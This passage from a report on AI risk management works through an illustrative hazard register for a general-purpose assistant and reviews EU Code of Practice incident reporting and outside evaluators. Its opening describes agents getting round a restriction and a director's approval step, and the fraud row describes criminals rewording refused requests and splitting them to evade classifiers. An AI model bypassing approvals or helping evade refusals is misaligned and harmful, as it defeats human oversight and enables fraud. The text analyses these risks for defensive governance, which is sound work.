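Malfunction better describes an agent getting round a restriction, though not perfectly. In ISO's 2025 draft, a machine malfunctions when it does not perform its intended function, and the listed causes include "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI. That phrase suits a system whose behaviour changes as it learns in use, such as a hand detector on a planer that gradually stops recognising gloves. But an agent can get round a restriction without having changed since its release. A design error or deficiency, also on the list, may describe that case more accurately, since the developer rewarded finishing the task without giving enough weight to the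 restriction.

If the developer intended the agents to complete the task within certain limits, they malfunctioned when they left those limits, even if they completed the task and did what their training had rewarded. A lathe that forced its own door open to finish a part would also be malfunctioning. The isolation in July failed too, which was a separate malfunction of the safeguard. For Hugging Face, the same event was a cybersecurity breach, which ISO lists as another cause of malfunction.

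A single incident can also involve both foreseeable misuse and a malfunction. Suppose an office manager gives an agent full access to the company's accounts, against the provider's instructions, and tells it to do whatever it takes to get an overdue order delivered by Friday. The agent finds that the order needs a director's approval and gets round the approval step. The manager's shortcut is foreseeable misuse, and the agent's is a malfunction. A provider that classes the event only as misuse may rewrite the instructions and leave the agent unchanged, while one that classes it only as a malfunction may retrain the agent without asking why the manager found it easier to give full access than to grant the few permissions the task needed.

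## A hazard register for a general-purpose assistant, worked through

A hazard register is a maintained table of identified hazards with their causes, estimates, measures and review dates. The illustrative register below uses an invented company, assistant and figures. It has only three completed rows, while a full register might have 70.

The assistant searches the web, reads pages and runs code. Twenty million people use the public version, and 8,000 small firms pay for a business version that can also connect to their files and email.

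### The order of work

The team starts with the **limits** of each version. The public version cannot send messages, make payments or post anything online, and its code runs in an isolated workspace. Users must be at least 18, but the only check is a date of birth they type in, so the team assumes that some are children. The usage policy forbids using the assistant for decisions about hiring, credit or school admission. The team, like a machine designer, still assesses these uses if customers will predictably try them.

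Next, the team lists the harms it considers unacceptable, such as a death, the loss of someone's savings, unlawful discrimination or an attack on a hospital, and works back from each to how it could happen. For example, it might trace a job applicant's unfair rejection back to someone who had too many applications to read and used the assistant to screen them.

Lists of harms come mostly from past cases, so the team also works forwards. It crosses eight **abilities**, such as writing persuasively, judging people and running code, with kinds of **access** and kinds of **user**. Adults and children on the public version have three kinds of access: text, web pages and code. Employees and administrators at business customers also have company files and email. That gives

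8 × (2 × 3 + 2 × 4) = 112 combinations.

The team adds six predictable behaviours to each combination: trusting an answer without checking it, leaving out a relevant fact, ignoring a rule to save time, approving an agent's action without reading it, growing dependent on the assistant, and sharing an account. The resulting 672 prompts take 56 hours at five minutes each, compared with 3,500 hours for the earlier grid of 3,000 work tasks. All of the time saved comes from using broader categories. The team can use a prompt such as "child, text only, personal advice, growing dependence" to see where to look, but someone still has to work out what could happen in that situation.

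Hazards from deliberate attackers need a separate search, because none of the six behaviours describes someone who wants to cause harm. For each unacceptable harm, security staff write a threat model.

Finally, the team records what it did not examine and why. It might list languages that nobody on the team speaks, and the effects of several years of daily use. Readers can then distinguish a hazard the team judged to be small from one it did not examine. Providers that follow the EU AI Office's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) similarly explain their uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use a model.

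### The columns

| Column | What the team enters | Entry to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| User | Who uses the product, and which version | "Bad actors" |
| Behaviour | What that person does, including any rule they break | "Misuse" |
| Hazard | The potential source of harm in the product | "Discrimination", which is a harm |
| Hazardous situation | Who is exposed to the hazard, and how | Users only, when others are exposed too |
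| Harm | The most severe harm that can realistically occur | A catastrophe with no evidence for the steps leading to it |
| Estimate | A central value and a range, or words where figures would be guesses | A single number |
| Measures by step | Design, then safeguards, then information | Warnings alone |
| Residual risk | What remains, and who accepts it | "Low" |
| Owner | One person who can change the product | A department |
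| Trigger for review | An event that someone can observe, or a date | "As needed" |

The estimate can be a verbal score, a matrix or a probability distribution under the Code. Touzet and colleagues describe a compromise in the British government's National Risk Register, which assigns numbers to otherwise qualitative judgements so that readers can compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

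The Code makes the executives who run research or products responsible for managing the risks. A different executive, who runs neither, monitors how well they do it. The monitor needs to be separate because an executive responsible for a hazard in the register may lose sales by reducing its risk.

### Three completed rows

Job titles stand in for the owners' names.

| | Screening applicants | Using the assistant as a counsellor | Fraud at scale |
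|---|---|---|---|
| User | Owner of a 12-person delivery firm, business version | A 15-year-old who gave a false date of birth, public version | A criminal group with hundreds of public accounts |
| Behaviour | Uploads 80 applications and asks for the best ten, against the usage policy | Confides in the assistant most nights for three months and tells nobody else | Has the assistant write messages and fake investment pages, and rewords any request it refuses |
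| Hazard | Rankings that may depend on age, sex or origin | Agreeable answers, at any hour, that may confirm a hopeless view | Fluent, personal messages in many languages at almost no cost |
| Hazardous situation | An applicant's chance of an interview depends on a ranking that nobody checks | The teenager is in danger, and no person knows | Someone with savings trusts the fraudster |
| Harm | A qualified person loses a job through discrimination | Suicide | Loss of life savings |
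| Estimate | 320 people a year (40 to 3,600) | 10,000 teenagers exposed (2,000 to 50,000); probability of death unknown | $8 million of added losses a year (0 to $100 million) |
| Design | Lists the same job-related facts for every applicant, and does not rank people | Does not play a friend or therapist | Cannot send messages or publish pages |
| Safeguards | Detects batches of applications and offers the list of facts | Checks whole conversations for signs of danger; offers contact with trained staff | Account checks, classifiers, searches for linked accounts, bans |
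| Information | A notice on upload about the employer's legal duties | Details of local crisis services | Warnings to banks and messaging companies |
| Residual risk | About 100 people a year (4 to 2,500); chief executive accepts it for six months | High; chief executive accepts it for three months at most | Uncertain; chief executive accepts it for one month |
| Owner | Head of business products | Head of the public service | Head of security |
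| Trigger for review | A link to recruitment software; a discrimination complaint; six months | A death or serious injury; a new voice or memory feature; three months | A new tool; an unexplained fall in bans; one month |

#### The delivery firm

The central estimate assumes that 5 percent of the 8,000 firms screen applicants this way, that each has 80 applicants a year, and that discrimination in the ranking costs 1 percent of them a job:

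8,000 × 0.05 × 80 × 0.01 = 320 people a year.

The team expects its measures to prevent 70 percent of these cases, which leaves 96, but thinks the true figure could be from 30 to 90 percent. The number left could be as low as 4, if the measures prevent 90 percent of the low estimate, or as high as 2,520, if they prevent 30 percent of the high one. The high estimate was 90 times the low one before the measures and is 630 times the low one after them. The team has probably reduced the risk, but it is less sure how much remains than it was about the original risk, so it should start by checking how many firms accept the list of facts.

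The machinery method is enough for this row. The owner is short of time and wants a driver, so a quick, acceptable way to compare licences and availability removes most of his reason to break the rule. Even if he knowingly wants to reject everyone over fifty, which would be abuse, an assistant that leaves out ages and does not rank people gives him less help in doing so.

#### The teenager

The figure of 10,000 assumes that 5 percent of the public version's users are children and that 1 percent of those children rely on it as a counsellor. The team leaves the probability of death unknown because it has no sound basis for estimating it. As with a machine, a verbal judgement is enough to act on, so the team puts this row at the top of the list because the harm is death and thousands of people are exposed.

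The measures can themselves cause harm. A teenager who fears that staff will call home may hide more or move to another service, so the register should list that risk in its own row. The team should ask clinicians and young people about it before choosing a design.

Machinery methods explain why the teenager behaves this way, but the tests have to come from security. OpenAI says Adam Raine repeatedly disguised his intentions, and a test that asks one frank question would miss that. Testers could hold conversations that run over several weeks and present the danger as fiction. Security teams usually ban people who keep getting round a safeguard, but a ban here could cut off the only place where the teenager is talking.

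#### The criminal group

The machinery method provides one strong measure for the fraud row, which is that the public version cannot send messages. Most of the other measures have to come from security methods, because the behaviour column can only describe what the group has already done. The team therefore attaches a threat model that lists the group's likely response to each safeguard. If the team adds account checks, the group may buy accounts from real people. If a classifier blocks investment pitches, the group may ask for harmless-looking paragraphs and assemble them elsewhere.

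The estimate counts only the losses that the assistant adds. Its low end is zero because the group could switch to another company's model and steal just as much. The team should record that possibility but not treat it as a reason to do nothing, since every provider could make the same argument.

A fall in the number of bans also needs investigation. The criminals may have left, or they may have learned to avoid detection.

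### When to stop looking

The team needs a rule for deciding when its search is complete enough. One option comes from biologists, who estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some twice. Suppose the company's engineers list 60 hazards and a second team, working separately, lists 50, with 40 on both lists. The second team found two-thirds of the engineers' hazards. If it also found two-thirds of all the hazards, the total is

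50 ÷ (40/60) = 75.

The two lists together contain 70 hazards, so about five are missing, or nearly 7 percent of the estimated total. The company could decide to stop once this share falls below 5 percent and two more sessions with new participants produce no hazard that needs a different safeguard, so here it would continue.

The calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Two teams of engineers would probably miss some of the same hazards. If 48 of their hazards matched, the estimated total would be 62.5 and the two lists together would contain 62, which would look almost complete even though a school counsellor might add ten more in an afternoon.

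The second team should therefore include outsiders, such as a recruiter, a discrimination lawyer, a counsellor and a bank's fraud investigator, as well as job applicants and teenagers. The Code also suggests research on how models affect vulnerable groups. OpenAI describes a related practice in which outside teams test models with their own methods, but each assesses a particular frontier capability.

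This rule suits the search for predictable behaviour. Attackers respond to what the company does, so the search for them has no comparable end, and the company needs to run it on a schedule instead.

### Testing the register against later incidents

To test the register's coverage, the company keeps a dated copy that nobody may edit. Six months later it collects, say, 40 incidents from its own records, court filings, news reports and incident databases. Someone outside the team then checks each incident against the old copy.

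Suppose 30 of 40 incidents match a row in the register. Coverage is then 75 percent, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A vague row such as "users may be harmed" would match every incident, so the company should count a match only if the row described the behaviour and named a measure against it. If 18 incidents pass that test, coverage is 45 percent.

For the other 22, the team has to improve its search if the hazard was missing, or finish the row if the hazard was listed too vaguely or without a measure.

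Passing the coverage test does not mean a measure worked. If an incident happened despite the measure, the owner has to find out whether anyone put it in place and, if so, why it failed.

A hazard register should begin before release and include the company's own staff as users. A register that covers only customers would have missed the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development.

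### What reopens a row

If the company lets the public version send email, it removes the main design measure against fraud, so the team has to reassess that row before launch. Similarly, for systemic risks, the AI Office's Code requires a provider that deliberately makes a change undermining its case for a model's safety to finish a new assessment before offering the change to customers.

Other grounds for an update under the Code include further training, more computing per answer, a material change in how people use the model, and a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model. Providers must also say in advance which foreseeable conditions would invalidate their reasons for accepting the risk. The trigger column lists these conditions for each row.

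Providers also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update in some cases, for example if a model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed. Six months is reasonable for the screening row but far too long for fraud.

The European Commission has confirmed that following the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the AI Act. However, the Code's safety chapter covers only systemic risks, and the chairs who drafted it assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. The company would probably have to review the screening and counselling rows on its own initiative.

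Reviews tied to releases can also miss changes in how a company uses its models internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR designed the assessment to be repeated periodically.

### Reporting serious incidents

A provider that follows the Code must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The deadline depends on what the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly.

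| Result | First report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider has to report an incident even if it only suspects that its model is reasonably likely to have caused the harm. It then has to send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, send a final report within 60 days after that, and keep the records for at least five years. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the European Commission has published a template for these reports. DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) covers separate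 draft guidance on incident reporting under the AI Act.

A provider would have ten days to report a death in the counselling row, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. That might be months after the death, when parents find the conversations. A provider that looks less carefully therefore gets more time. The Code partly corrects for this by requiring providers to review sources such as police and media reports, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report incidents.

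act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time a provider hears of an incident. The company has to decide beforehand which records to keep, and weigh keeping them against a teenager's privacy. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though the law firm thinks it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

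### Dividing the work between provider and deployer

The delivery firm is a deployer, and neither it nor the provider can complete the screening row alone. The provider can test the rankings for bias and compare behaviour across thousands of customers. The firm knows what the job requires, who applied and whether anyone read the rejected applications.

The provider can sensibly take responsibility for the model's abilities, the built-in safeguards and patterns of misuse across customers. The deployer can take responsibility for its own users, the tools it connects and the people who check the results. Each measure needs one responsible party. Otherwise a school may assume the provider will notice a pupil in danger, while the provider assumes a teacher will.

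Under the Code's transparency chapter, a provider gives companies that build products on its model the documentation intended for them. It also answers their requests for other information they need about the model's abilities and limits, normally within 14 days. That is adequate for planning a product but slow during an incident. Most providers of free and open-source models are exempt, unless the model poses systemic risk.

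The delivery firm only uses a finished product, so this part of the Code does not help it. A firm with 12 employees will not maintain a hazard register. The provider could send it one page with the rows that concern small employers and a simple way to report problems.

### Outside reviewers in 2026

Outside review has already found errors that a company missed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In its review of the August edition, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

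Reviewers now also work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a METR team with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they are justified. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers therefore know that something is missing but cannot check the reasoning.

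In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations, including METR. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI and can publicly explain the limits of their work, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. This review is close to what a register needs, because the reviewers look at what the company chose to test as well as the results.

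NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short but considers the partners credible and the investigations valuable.

Evaluators' independence is harder to secure when the company pays them. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is funding the consultancy Accenture to evaluate its models, and that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic acknowledges pooled or government funding would be better, but says neither exists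 yet.

The Code offers some protection here. Providers must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to an established one. Providers normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

Evaluators need relevant expertise as well as access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, also wants expert evaluators and repeatable tests. Apollo's pilot covers models that subvert their developers' control, and METR's reviews cover automated research, but assessing the screening and counselling rows requires people who know employment law and adolescent mental health.

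### The cost, and the danger of paperwork

The invented register takes little work to write. Five people working through all 672 prompts together would spend a combined 280 hours, or 35 working days. If each of the 70 rows then took three days of work to complete, the total would be 245 days, a little over a year of work for one person.

Acting on the register costs far more. If trained staff spent half an hour a month with each of the 10,000 teenagers, they would need 60,000 hours a year, which is about 35 full-time jobs. Outside evaluation is expensive too. Apollo's pilot alone takes 24 months of staff time. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work.

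A register can also become paperwork, since a company could fill in 70 rows without changing its product. Feakins and colleagues describe a similar problem, "paper safety", in which documents merely rubber-stamp a decision. They also report a critic's view that AI developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases.

Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) wanted the recommendations in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* to be measurable "or at least documentable". This is a reasonable minimum when nobody can yet measure a risk, but a company can meet it with documents alone, so such guidance can unintentionally encourage companies to do no more.

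Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims that outsiders could cleanly verify. A good register answers part of this objection by including claims that someone can test, such as "Our measures prevent 70 percent of cases in which small firms rank applicants." But Cotra is writing about loss of control, which has no settled methods of measurement, and entering a claim in a register does not make it testable.

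Recording which product decision each row changed, and when, helps keep the register from becoming mere paperwork. If 60 of the 70 rows have changed nothing after a year, the product may already have been well protected, or nobody may be using the register. An outside reviewer could find out which by choosing ten of those 60 rows at random and, in a controlled test, trying the behaviour each describes.
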